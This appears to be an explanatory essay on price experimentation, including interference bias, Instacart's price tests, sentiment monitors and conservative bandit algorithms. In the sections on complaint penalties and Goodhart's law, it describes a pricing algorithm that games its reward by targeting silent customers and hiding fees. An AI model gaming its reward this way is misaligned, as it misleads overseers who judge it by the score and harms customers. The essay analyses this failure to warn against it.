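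Customers' reactions may also depend on what the seller did earlier. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Wan, Sun and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of how this can prevent an algorithm from learning when feedback isn't labelled with the decision that caused it. In odd rounds, option A causes no loss and option B causes a loss of 1, which the algorithm observes a round later. In even rounds, both options cause an immediate loss of 1 if the algorithm has just picked A, and no loss if it has just picked B. The algorithm therefore observes losses of 0, 1, 0, 1 whatever it picks, and can never learn which option caused no loss in the odd rounds.

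By the usual measure, the algorithm's regret then grows in proportion to time. That measure compares each choice with an alternative in the same round, holding everyone's past reactions fixed. Wan and colleagues prefer policy regret, which is closer to what a seller wants to know because it compares the algorithm with one that had used a single option from the start, with everyone reacting to that option. Under policy regret, learning is possible as long as reactions depend on a limited number of past rounds, and regret grows at worst roughly as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds.

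The method is again to hold each option for a long time, but now for longer than both the delay and people's memory. If the delivery app's customers remembered prices for as long as the catalogue retailer's did, the app would have to hold each price for more than 28 months.

### When the comparison group gets angry too

Fixed groups provide the missing labels, but they can fail because of interference, which occurs when what a seller does to one group also affects the comparison group.

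Suppose the app randomly assigns 50,000 customers to $10 and 50,000 to $10.50, and a newspaper prints two receipts for the same dinner side by side. Customers who paid the higher price feel cheated, and those who paid the lower price worry that they will be charged more next time. If 3% of each group leaves, the app loses 3,000 customers worth $600,000, but the test shows no difference in departures between the groups. A larger test would estimate that difference more precisely, but it would still be zero.

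Let a be the effect of a group's own price rise on its profit per customer, and b the effect of the other group's price rise. If everybody paid the higher price, profit per customer would change by a + b. The test compares the groups with each other, so it measures a − b and is off by 2b. This is a simplified version of the formula that Johari and colleagues derive for small price changes. It holds when the two groups are equal in size and otherwise alike.

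Johari and colleagues study how interference between products can make price rises look worse than they are. When a shop raises the price of half its products, some customers switch to the other half. Suppose earnings fall by 10 cents on the products with higher prices and rise by 15 cents on the others. The test compares the two groups and shows a loss of 25 cents, but raising every price would have gained 5. A price rise that really loses money always looks bad in such a test, so the error can only make a profitable rise look unprofitable. Using figures from Airbnb's markets in major American cities, Johari and colleagues find that every market they examined could produce the wrong sign.

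Backlash reverses the direction of the error. Suppose a is +20 cents and b is −30 cents because publicity about the higher price puts off everyone else. The test then shows a gain of 50 cents, but raising the price for everyone would lose 10 cents. Backlash therefore makes sellers too willing to raise prices, whereas substitution makes them too cautious. If both occur, the test could err in either direction.

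Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) measured the first kind directly at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They sorted listings into clusters that travellers tended to view together. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower booking fees to each listing separately. In the rest, they put every listing in a cluster in the same fee group, so travellers had less opportunity to switch between groups. By comparing the two designs, they estimated that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the drop in bookings measured when fees were assigned listing by listing. A second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, gave an estimate of 54%, but that result could easily be due to chance.

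Clusters help because travellers rarely look for a room in two cities at once. The delivery app could use whole towns as clusters, so that backlash confined to one town would show up in that town's results. But a national news story would reach every town, so the app would have to compare its sales with a forecast of what they would have been without the story, and such a forecast can easily be wrong by 3%.

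### Customers who notice an experiment

Customers can also react to the experiment itself. Price-tracking websites publish charts of Amazon products' price histories, and Wu and colleagues reproduce one for paper towels in 2021, in which the price jumps between two levels. Such charts make it easier for customers to wait for a discount, and this waiting leads switchback experiments to overstate price sensitivity.

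Two test prices cannot show how large this error is. When many customers delay their purchases, the same data could come from customers who are sensitive to price but impatient, or insensitive to price but patient. Wu and colleagues solve this by adding a third price. Suppose the app alternates between $10, $9.50 and $9, and each 50-cent cut would actually add 4,000 orders. Because some customers wait, the app records 6,000 more orders at $9.50 than at $10, and another 5,000 at $9. Customers gain more by waiting at $10 than at $9.50, so the 1,000-order difference between the two increases measures how much they wait. Subtracting it from the second increase gives the true effect of each cut, 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 orders.

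The correction works because waiting is predictable. It depends on how much customers expect to save, and it affects orders at the price where they wait. Anger about being in an experiment doesn't have to depend on the size of the discount, and it may reduce orders at every price. If it removes 2,000 orders at each of the three prices, the differences in orders between prices stay the same, and the corrected estimate misses the loss entirely.

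### Instacart's price tests

This is close to what happened at Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%. The company wrote on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible.

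In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and its partners Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union recruited 437 volunteers to compare prices on Instacart. In five sessions, each for a different Safeway or Target shop, the volunteers filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers removed incomplete and incorrect entries and analysed the remaining 193.

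About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average. In one case, all shoppers saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

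The researchers found no sign that prices depended on age, income, race, sex or past use of Instacart, which is consistent with the company's statement that it assigned customers at random. Random assignment also weakens the study's best-known estimate, that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much extra only if it were repeatedly assigned the more expensive basket, and the study did not follow anyone over time.

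Groundwork Collaborative published the findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform, though retailers may still charge different prices at different shops. Instacart denied that it had used personal data or changed prices in response to demand, but conceded that the tests "missed the mark for some customers". In the same month, it agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate US Federal Trade Commission case about how it advertised free delivery and enrolled people in its paid membership.

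Some shoppers may have blamed Target for prices that Instacart set. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and testing how much to add to them. An angry shopper might well have stopped buying from Target, and Target's pricing records would contain no decision that could explain the loss.

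### What an algorithm could have learned

Learning that some customers were shown $3.99 for eggs and others $4.79 angered people more than either price did by itself; the difference caused the scandal. An algorithm that compares the two prices would not detect the effect, because the news reached customers who had seen either one. Showing everyone the same price would have prevented the scandal, but an algorithm that can only choose among prices within a test does not have that option.

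More detailed data would help only a little. Instacart could check whether customers assigned high prices were more likely to leave after the story than those assigned low ones. Because the assignment was random, any difference would reliably measure the harm done by the high prices themselves. But customers did not know which group they had been in, so the two groups may have reacted in the same way. Instacart could also compare the ten retailers it said had run tests with those that had not, but this would miss customers who blamed Instacart and stopped using it altogether.

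Instacart's totals show no drop. In the first three months of 2026, customers placed 91.2 million orders, 10% more than a year earlier, and transaction value rose 13%, according to Instacart (2026). In the third quarter, orders again rose 10%, to 91.4 million, and transaction value rose 15%, as secwatch.observer's *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B* (2026) reports. The 10% increase implies about 83 million orders in the third quarter of 2025, when the volunteers were collecting their screenshots.

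The simplest reading is that the scandal did little lasting harm. People often forget such episodes, and Instacart stopped the tests within two weeks. Many customers may have disliked what they read but kept ordering because the alternative was a trip to the supermarket. A buyer willing to pay $17 billion presumably did not expect customers to leave soon.

The same figures are consistent with a considerable loss, because nobody knows how fast Instacart would have grown without the scandal. If orders would otherwise have risen by 12% in early 2026 instead of the reported 10%, the company lost about two million orders in three months. At its average revenue of about $11 an order, that is about $22 million.

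Other factors could have hidden such a loss. During that quarter, the grocery chains Hy-Vee and Raley's began charging the same prices on Instacart as in their shops, which may have attracted customers. Transaction value also includes orders on the websites Instacart runs for grocers, so if a customer deleted the Instacart app in anger and ordered from her grocer's own site, her spending might still be included. Revenue is even less informative because advertising and other income now makes up 30% of it (Rijo, 2026, *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*).

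Both readings fit the evidence, and neither is consistent with a collapse. Whether or not customers left, Instacart and its retailers can no longer run these tests on the platform, so they have certainly lost whatever the tests were earning them and whatever they would have learned from further tests.

### Anger at a plan, and laws that affect everyone

Wendy's faced a backlash before it had changed any prices. In February 2024, its chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the company would start testing dynamic pricing as early as 2025, using digital menu boards. News reports compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing, and people on social media called for a boycott. Within days, Wendy's said it had no plans to raise prices when its restaurants were busiest.

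Any customers the company lost that month had been paying its ordinary prices. An algorithm that links losses to prices would have attributed the losses to those prices, and might have estimated that burgers were too expensive. The cause was something said on a call with investors, and no pricing system records those remarks.

New laws are even harder to trace to one firm's decisions. Before Instacart's tests became news, New York had already passed a law requiring many companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative also lists bills in Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, California and Pennsylvania, as well as a federal bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in July 2025. Many more state bills followed in 2026. Instacart's tests may have added support for these bills, but they cannot have started the movement. Many of the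 earlier bills targeted prices based on personal data, which Instacart says its tests did not use.

Such laws also apply to companies that have never run a price test. Suppose one grocer's experiment leads to a law that costs 50 grocers $1 million each, including 49 that never charged the test price. The grocer that ran the experiment pays only 2% of the $50 million total, so even a perfect record of its own losses would greatly understate the harm.

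## Sentiment monitors and the customers they do not hear

Customers often write about a price that angers them long before the seller's accounts show any loss. A sentiment monitor scans posts, reviews and complaints for anger, then raises an alarm or feeds a score to the pricing system. Such monitors seem well suited to detecting losses that appear in sales data late or under the wrong price, because a complaint can arrive within minutes and the customer usually explains what caused it, which customers who leave seldom do.

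### How a monitor works

The monitor first collects text, much of it irrelevant. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, bought every tweet over two years that contained the name or Twitter handle of one of seven large American airlines, more than 11 million in all. Nearly half had nothing to do with airlines, and many of these were about Manchester United or arenas named after airlines. Among the rest, only 58% used the airline's handle, so a company that read only messages addressed to it would have missed about two in five.

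The monitor then classifies each message by how angry it is and what it is about. Gans and colleagues used a program that estimated how likely a tweet was to come with a sad face rather than a happy one. It did well on very positive and very negative tweets but often rated sarcastic complaints as praise. Sorting by subject helped, since tweets that mentioned delays rose twice as much as other tweets when more flights ran late.

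Next, the monitor compares the amount of anger with its normal level, which changes over time. In the part of the airline data that the researchers could match to a city, tweets rose from about 1,500 a day to more than 2,500 in two years, so a fixed limit would soon have set off alarms on ordinary days. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector that uses a method from disease surveillance. It compares the number of posts in each short interval with the number expected, and signals when the excess is too large to be chance.

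Finally, the company acts on the result. It can alert a person, who decides what to do. It can pause price changes automatically until someone investigates. Or it can subtract a penalty from the algorithm's reward for each complaint, so that the algorithm learns to avoid prices that make people angry.

Management researchers recommend some form of monitoring. Bertini and Koenigsberg want companies to watch the limits they set on an algorithm, partly to learn how price changes affect the rest of the business. Spann and colleagues advise managers to talk to customers too, because purchases do not reveal every concern. They suggest that an algorithm could track customers' reactions to frequent price changes and change prices less often. Gizem Yalcin Williams, who worked on the same research, argues in Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers* that even automated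 decisions need human involvement.

None of this work tested a sentiment monitor. No one seems to have published a field trial of one connected to a pricing algorithm, so any judgement has to rest on evidence about the separate parts.

Alerts, pauses and penalties fail in different ways. An alert depends on the person who receives it to respond well, as Uber's slow response to the Sydney siege showed. A pause takes effect at once, but it loses revenue at every false alarm, and anyone who can produce a burst of angry posts, including a competitor, can trigger one. It also distorts a price test, because the seller stops recording results at the higher price in the weeks when customers are angriest. A penalty can do the most damage, because the algorithm will favor any action that reduces it.

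### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain to try to change matters, which he called voice. Parents who are unhappy with a school can move their child or speak to the principal, and many speak to the principal because moving the child may mean selling the house. A sentiment monitor misses exit, as well as complaints made in private, such as to a neighbour.

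Hirschman saw that competition could make customers complain less, because they can easily leave, or more, because the company has more reason to listen. Gans and colleagues used the airline tweets to find out which effect is stronger. For each airline, city and day, they counted the tweets from people who gave that city as their home, and compared the count with how many of the airline's flights from the city were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late. After removing unusual periods, such as the days around Hurricane Sandy, they had about 3.9 million tweets and could match 36% of them to a home city.

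People complained slightly more when service got worse. On days when an airline's delays were one standard deviation above their usual level, the number of tweets was 0.078 standard deviations higher. That is well within normal daily variation, so an airline could not have recognised a single bad day from the number of tweets alone.

The effect was much larger where customers had less choice. In cities where the airline ran 30% to 50% of the flights, the same increase in delays produced about 85% more additional tweets than in cities where it ran less than 15%. Where it ran more than half, the response more than doubled.

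Gans and colleagues explain this by arguing that a dominant airline earns more from each traveller and so tries harder to keep them, and that travellers complain because they expect a result. The airlines' replies fit this account. They answered just over a fifth of tweets, and were more likely to answer people from cities they dominated or people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. A simpler explanation is that travellers with few alternatives can only complain. On either account, complaints respond most strongly where customers are least able to leave.

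The delivery app would then get the fewest complaints in towns where several rival apps compete, which is also where a price increase is likely to drive away the most people. The study supports this only indirectly, because it covers delays rather than prices and the researchers did not observe which travellers stopped flying with an airline.

Exit and voice can also occur together. Shala and colleagues cite research in which people who judged that a company had behaved wrongly were more inclined both to complain and to buy less. Complaints therefore contain information about departures, but the number of silent departures per complaint can vary greatly between customer groups.

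### Complaints about the wrong thing

Customers who do complain may not complain about the price. *Customer Voice on Two-Sided Platforms*, by Xu, Wei and Zhu, examines surge pricing in ride-hailing. Its data came from millions of rides on China's biggest ride-hailing service, according to Semenov's *How Rideshare Surge Pricing Impacts Complaints*. On an average trip, surge pricing made the driver 1.13 times more likely to receive a low rating or a formal complaint.

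Complaints reduce a driver's later income, even though drivers do not set the fares. Those caused by surge pricing cancelled about 23% of what the driver had gained from the higher fare. When the platform capped its surge prices, surge pricing had a smaller effect on complaints and people used the service more. Lower fares would have attracted some of that extra use even if nobody had resented the old ones, so the increase does not measure goodwill alone.

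A monitor that tracks only complaints about price would have missed much of this anger, because customers complained about rude drivers or dirty cars instead. Similarly, a customer of the delivery app who resents paying $10.50 may write that the food was cold. Filtering messages by subject gives a clearer signal when customers name the real cause of their anger, as they did with late flights, but it discards evidence when they blame something else.

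The app can avoid this problem in a price test with fixed groups by counting all complaints from each group, whatever they are about. Suppose 2% of orders at $10 lead to a complaint, and the higher price raises this by 13%, to 2.26%. By the same rule of thumb as for departures, the app needs about 49,000 orders per group to detect the difference. If each group has 15,000 customers who order once a week, that takes less than four weeks, whereas departures would not begin for twelve. Complaints are therefore early evidence that a price annoys people, although they cannot show how many will leave.

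### What a penalty on complaints teaches

A seller runs into trouble when it puts a price on each complaint and lets the algorithm minimise the total. Suppose half of the app's 100,000 customers live in towns where it has little competition, and half in towns with several rival apps. Four weeks at $10.50 drive away 1% of each group. Of the customers who leave, 40% complain first in the towns with little competition, compared with only 10% in the competitive towns.

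The test therefore produces 250 complaints and 1,000 departures, and the departures cost $200,000. A careful seller who knew both totals would set the penalty at $800 per complaint.

| Per customer, over four weeks at $10.50 | Little competition | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin | +$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| Actual cost of departures | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Actual result | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Penalty for complaints | −$3.20 | −$0.80 |
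| Result in the algorithm's reward | −$1.70 | +$0.70 |

If the algorithm has to charge everybody the same price, the penalty works because it averages $2 per customer, which equals the real loss. The algorithm then correctly chooses $10.

If the algorithm can set a different price in each town, it will charge $10 where customers complain and $10.50 where they leave without complaining. Its reward then shows a gain of $35,000 every four weeks, while the app loses $25,000. Complaints fall from 250 to 50. A manager looking only at the reward and complaints would conclude that the penalty had worked very well.

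This can happen whenever the algorithm varies prices by something related to complaining, such as the time of day, the type of restaurant or the customer's age, even if it has no data on where customers live.

A separate penalty for each kind of customer would correct the error, but the seller would first have to measure how many customers of that kind leave per complaint. That takes about 30,000 customers in fixed groups for each kind, so the app would need 60,000 customers for two kinds and 300,000 for ten, three times as many as it has. A seller that has measured departures this well could include them directly in the reward.

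### Why most alarms are false

Using the monitor only to raise alarms avoids this problem, but scandals are so rare that most of the alarms would be false. Suppose scandals begin in 0.5% of weeks, as they do at the app's higher price. Suppose also that the monitor detects 90% of them early enough for the company to act, and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other weeks.

Over 10,000 weeks there would be 50 scandals, and the monitor would detect 45. In the remaining 9,950 weeks it would raise 199 false alarms. Only 45 of the 244 alarms, or about 18%, would be real, even though the monitor would be right in 98% of all weeks.

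The app would receive an alarm about every 41 weeks, but a real one only about every four years. There is a 44% chance that the first four alarms would all be false. By then, whoever receives them may well have stopped taking them seriously.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in no more than about 0.45% of quiet weeks. Many detectors check for anger every hour or more often, so the error rate allowed per check is much lower. If errors in different hours are independent, keeping false alarms to even 2% of weeks allows no more than one false alarm in about 8,300 hourly checks.

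If the company lowers the monitor's alarm threshold, the monitor catches more scandals but also raises more false alarms. The table compares three thresholds, using invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Scandals detected | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real | Share of the damage that a response must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 60% | 43% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 18% | 33% |
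| Low | 98% | 10% | 5% | 47% |

The last column shows how much of the damage from each detected scandal a quick response would have to prevent for $10.50 to be worth charging. Not counting customers who leave quietly, the higher price loses an average of $12,500 a week because of scandals. If every alarm, real or false, costs $100,000 in refunds and staff time, the prevented damage has to cover both the $12,500 and the cost of the alarms. At the medium threshold, the response would have to prevent a third of the damage.

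Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about 12 false alarms for each additional scandal detected. At $100,000 each, these false alarms cost $1.2 million, which is worth paying if a prompt response to the scandal saves more than that. Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 199 false alarms per additional scandal, which cost nearly $20 million, twice as much as the scandal itself.

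The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee just spends ten minutes reading posts, false alarms do little harm and the low threshold makes sense. If the alarm freezes every price in the company, only the high threshold may be worth having. A company could reasonably use both, with a low threshold for alerts and a high one for automatic pauses.

### Detecting a firestorm early

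*How to Extinguish an Online Brand Firestorm* (Herhausen, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) analysed 472,995 negative customer posts in 89 online communities run by large American companies. A complaint was especially likely to spread if its author used strongly emotional language, had close ties to other members and wrote in the community's usual style. This suggests that a monitor should look for these signs and treat an angry regular as a bigger risk than an angry stranger.

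They also compared the companies' responses. Not responding was the worst choice, and explanations worked best for posts with a lot of intense emotion. This gives some support for alerting a person, who can write an explanation, rather than having software change a price without one. But the companies chose which posts to answer and how, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

The researchers excluded posts with pictures or links to other websites because they could not control for the influence of outside material. But such material is often what matters most in a pricing scandal. Screenshots in a published report turned Instacart's price tests into a scandal, and probably few of the people who read about it belonged to an Instacart community.

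Other researchers look for sudden changes in attention. *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks* (Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2020) examines 21 Twitter firestorms from 2011 to 2014, including ones against McDonald's and the airline KLM. Every half hour, the researchers counted how often people had mentioned each account in the previous twelve hours. The count for the most-mentioned account jumped at the start of every firestorm. Good news can cause the same jump, so they also tracked changes in wording, such as whether people stopped writing about themselves and turned against someone else.

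They concluded that changes in wording alone could reveal an outbreak early and precisely. However, all 21 cases were firestorms, and the only quiet periods they examined were the eight days before each one, among users who went on to take part. The study shows that wording changes detectably in a firestorm, but it provides little evidence of how many false alarms the method would raise in years of ordinary traffic.

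Sarcasm has long been a problem for such tools. Strathern and colleagues found that counting words missed many cynical tweets. Shala and colleagues report that automated analysis of firestorms has typically been only 70% to 75% accurate, and has done much worse on apparently positive posts in very sarcastic discussions. A language model can judge each comment in the context of the whole discussion, which should help a good deal.

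Shala and colleagues built a monitor of this kind and tested it on 200 Reddit discussions, half of them firestorms. The model analyzes the whole discussion again after every five new comments. It estimates the share of negative comments, how much people are egging one another on, and how many are adding to the conflict. The system issues a warning when all three estimates pass their thresholds and the model classifies the discussion as an ongoing or emerging firestorm. It caught a large share of the firestorms after only a few comments.

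The calm discussions in the test were unusually easy to recognise. Of the 100, 85 came from science forums, and none of the firestorms did. All 15 discussions from consumer forums were firestorms. The test therefore cannot show whether the model can tell a growing scandal from the ordinary complaints every large company gets, which is what a seller needs it to do.

The thresholds would also suit a seller badly. Shala and colleagues chose the combination with the highest value of

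2 × (share of firestorms detected) − (share of calm discussions flagged) − (a small penalty for slow detection).

They gave detection double weight because missing a firestorm costs more than a false alarm. Under this rule, detecting one percentage point more firestorms justifies two percentage points more false alarms. That may be sensible when half of all discussions are firestorms. But if scandals occur in 0.5% of weeks, the trade adds about 400 false alarms for each extra scandal detected. At $100,000 per alarm, the seller would spend about $40 million to detect a scandal that costs $10 million.

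The test is also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. The researchers used 40 of the calm discussions to set the thresholds, which left 60 for testing. By the rule of three, even zero false alarms in those 60 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 5%. Better models will probably misread fewer posts, but researchers can only measure how often a monitor raises false alarms by running it over many ordinary weeks.

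### Angry about something that did not happen

A monitor can classify every post correctly and still mislead the seller, because customers can be angry about something the company has not done. In 2026 Walmart was replacing paper price tags in its American shops with digital displays that staff can update centrally. AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) reports that social media posts falsely implied that the displays scan shoppers' faces or phones to charge each person a different price.

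The company had been denying such plans for months, but the false posts were still in the news in October. Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026), published in March, states that everyone in a shop pays the same price regardless of demand or time of day, and that staff usually change prices outside shopping hours. In June, Walmart's chief operating officer repeated that the displays were not for surge pricing, according to Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026). In September, its chief executive, John Furner, promised that the company would not base prices on who a shopper is or the time of day, according to ABC News' *Walmart denies using personal info to set prices* (2026).

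A monitor would have correctly detected many angry posts about Walmart and its prices. A pause would have achieved nothing, because there were no personalised prices to stop. A penalty would have been worse, because it would have reduced the reward for whatever prices the company was charging at the time. If the rumour then faded in a week when the price of milk was low, the algorithm could wrongly learn that low milk prices reduce anger.

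A person who received an alert could at least have worked out that the company needed to explain itself. Even explaining had limited success here, perhaps because the suspicion had some basis. AsiaOne notes that companies are often unclear about what customer data they collect and how they use it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that firms selling tools for tailoring prices and promotions had at least 250 clients. Shoppers cannot see what a display is connected to, so they may reasonably worry about what a shop could do with it later.

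Mistaken anger can still harm a company. Legislators in at least 30 states considered bills on pricing in 2026, and Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices. A seller therefore has good reason to track such anger, but should not let an algorithm treat it as a reliable judgment of the seller's prices.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Complaints may be a reasonable sign of resentment as long as nobody is trying to reduce their number. Once an algorithm is rewarded for reducing complaints, it will do so in whatever way costs the company least, which is seldom to charge fairer prices.

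A simulation of a fairness score shows how easily this happens. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, who worked at the Spanish bank BBVA, gave a pricing algorithm a reward with one part for price and another for fairness. They defined fairness as charging similar prices to different groups of customers, and started from a standard measure of equality called Jain's index. For n groups with average prices g₁ to gₙ, it is

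J = (g₁ + … + gₙ)² / (n × (g₁² + … + gₙ²)),

which equals 1 when every group pays the same.

An algorithm could improve its score on the fairness index by making everything more expensive. If one group pays $2 and another pays $10, the index is 0.69. Charging both groups $10 more raises it to 0.94, because $12 and $20 are proportionally closer. Maestre and colleagues noticed this and applied the index to the difference between each price and the highest price allowed. If that maximum is $22, the cheaper pair of prices scores 0.94 and the more expensive pair scores 0.69.

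With the corrected index, the simulated algorithm charged four invented groups of customers much more equal prices while still earning good revenue. But the score is still perfect whenever all groups pay the same price below the maximum. An algorithm could therefore raise the price of snow shovels for everybody after a storm without lowering its score, even though most people in the Canadian survey thought that unfair.

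Counting complaints instead of price differences opens other loopholes, and the simplest is to hide the price. Suppose the delivery app's algorithm can also choose how to present a charge. With $10.50 on the menu, it receives 250 complaints in four weeks and a penalty of $200,000. With $10 on the menu and a 50-cent fee that appears only on the receipt, fewer customers notice, and it receives 100 complaints and a penalty of $80,000. Customers pay the same amount either way, but hiding the fee improves the reward by $120,000. The algorithm can learn to do this without any intent to deceive, because it tries both versions and keeps the one that scores better. Customers who later discover the fee may be angrier than if the menu had shown the full price.

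Employees whose bonuses depend on the score have the same incentive. They can bury the complaint form, give vouchers only to people who complain in public, or stop answering complaints. Gans and colleagues found that people who received a reply from an airline were more likely to tweet at it again, so ignoring customers should reduce the number of complaints. But in the communities that Herhausen and colleagues studied, ignoring a complaint was the least effective way to stop it from spreading. A company that follows the score would have fewer complaints in an ordinary week but a greater risk of a firestorm.

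Gans and colleagues describe an older line of research that points in the opposite direction. When a company cannot easily observe its own failures, it gains by making it easier to complain, because it learns from each complaint about customers it would otherwise lose without knowing why. A seller that wants this information has to accept more complaints, and it can do so only if it penalises neither the algorithm nor the staff for the increase.

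## Conservative exploration: limits on how far a test may go

A sentiment monitor can detect backlash only after a price has angered someone, but a seller can also limit a price test in advance. In conservative exploration, an algorithm may experiment only while its earnings stay above a set fraction of what the seller's usual policy would have earned. Other limits apply to the prices themselves, such as a ban on increases.

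### A budget for trying new options

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants a bandit algorithm to choose the content of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. One of the algorithm's options is the baseline, which is what the company does now and which earns μ₀ per round on average. The manager chooses α, the share of that income the company can afford to lose. After every round t, the algorithm's total expected reward must be at least

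(1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The algorithm's budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this floor. Each round on the baseline adds α × μ₀ to the budget, and each round on an option that earns less than (1 − α) × μ₀ reduces it. Because the condition applies after every round, the algorithm cannot lose heavily at first and make up for it later.

In each round, the algorithm first picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and margin of error, as it would if it had no limit. It then calculates what the budget would be if it tried that option, using pessimistic estimates. To get these, it subtracts the margin of error from each new option's average, both for the rounds it has already played and for the one it is about to play. If the budget would stay at zero or above, it tries the new option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

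Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm never breaks the limit, with a probability the manager can set in advance, such as 95%. With K new options and T rounds, its regret is at most about

√(T × K × L) + K × L / (α × μ₀),

where L grows with the logarithm of T. The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit, and the second is the price of caution.

The obvious alternative is to play the baseline until the budget can cover all future exploration, then start learning. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1 / (α × μ₀). If α is 5% and the baseline earns 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the factor is 40. Interleaving baseline plays with exploration adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and no algorithm can reduce the regret further by more than a logarithmic factor. In simulations with a 10% limit, the average regret from interleaving eventually came close to that of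 an unrestricted bandit.

### The delivery app with a 5% limit

With α at 5%, the delivery app has to average at least $190,000 a week, and every week at $10 adds $10,000 to its budget. If a test price might earn only $150,000 in a week, $40,000 below the floor, the app has to charge $10 for four weeks before trying that price for one. Each additional $10,000 of possible shortfall adds another week to the wait.

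| Worst result the app allows for in one test week | Weeks at $10 needed first |
|---|---|
| $190,000 | 0 |
| $150,000 | 4 |
| Nothing | 19 |
| The usual $200,000, minus a $10 million scandal | 999 |

To be sure it stayed within the limit even if a scandal broke out, the app would have to wait 999 weeks, or about 19 years, before testing $10.50 for one week. A manager willing to lose half the margin would still have to wait 99 weeks.

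If the app leaves scandals out of the reward, as ordinary sales data do, the rule permits the test immediately. After a trial on 1,000 customers, the pessimistic estimate for $10.50 would be about $232,000 a week, far above the floor. Each week at $10.50 would add more than $40,000 to the budget, over four times as much as a week at the usual price. After a year, the algorithm would have more than $2 million to use for testing prices that might be even riskier.

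The 999 weeks come from applying the limit to actual results. The theorem applies it to expected reward, so a scandal counts only at its average cost, which is $50,000 a week at $10.50. The expected weekly margin at that price is $187,500, only $2,500 below the floor. An app that knew this could charge $10.50 for four weeks after a single week at $10. It would meet the theorem's condition even if a scandal broke out on the first day, because the actual loss does not enter the calculation.

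But the app does not know the risk, so it must estimate the expected reward from its results. The theorem assumes that results vary no more than under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, measured in units that keep every average between 0 and 1. If weekly results can differ by $10 million, the app needs a unit of about $5 million to be sure of meeting this assumption. With that unit, the margin of error after a year of test weeks without a scandal is still about $3.8 million a week, and the pessimistic estimate for $10.50 is a huge loss.

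Wu and colleagues assume that no option loses money on average, so their algorithm replaces a negative estimate with zero. The app would therefore need 19 weeks at $10 for every week at $10.50. At that pace, the app would need about 230 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one scandal. The larger unit also increases the regret from caution, which in dollars grows with the square of the unit. A unit of $250,000 would be enough for ordinary weeks, and replacing it with $5 million makes this regret 400 times as large.

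A second version of the algorithm does limit actual losses, and it assumes only that rewards stay between 0 and 1. It tries a new option only if the budget could absorb a round that earns nothing. The extra loss from caution then depends on 1 / (α × μ₀)², which is 1,600 instead of 40 in the earlier example. This version still does not account for a round that earns less than nothing, such as one that causes a scandal.

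Conservative exploration therefore can't account for scandals unless the reward includes them, and then it allows almost no testing. It works better for moderate losses that appear quickly, such as a fall in orders.

### When customers differ or remember

A seller often knows something about each customer, and its usual policy may treat customers differently. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to this case. Its algorithm estimates how each feature of an offer affects the reward and keeps a set of estimates that fit the data. It tries a new offer only if the total reward would stay above the floor under the worst estimate in the set.

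The loss from caution here does not grow with the number of rounds. But the guaranteed limit on how many rounds the algorithm spends on the baseline grows roughly with the square of the noise in the rewards, so including a scandal would again make that limit much higher.

The limit applies to total income across all customers. With α at 5%, an algorithm could earn nothing from one customer in twenty and still stay within the limit. The limit protects the company's income, but it does little for a small group of customers who feel cheated.

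Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider settings where today's action changes tomorrow's circumstances. In these settings, an algorithm cannot guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall too far below the baseline's, because even the best policy can be unlucky. Allowing for luck would require slack that grows with the square root of time, which would steadily weaken the guarantee. They therefore set a lower limit on the expected reward of the policies the algorithm has used.

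The algorithm chooses one policy for each episode, which lasts many rounds. At the start of each episode, it checks whether the new policy would stay within the limit under pessimistic estimates. If not, it uses the baseline for the whole episode.

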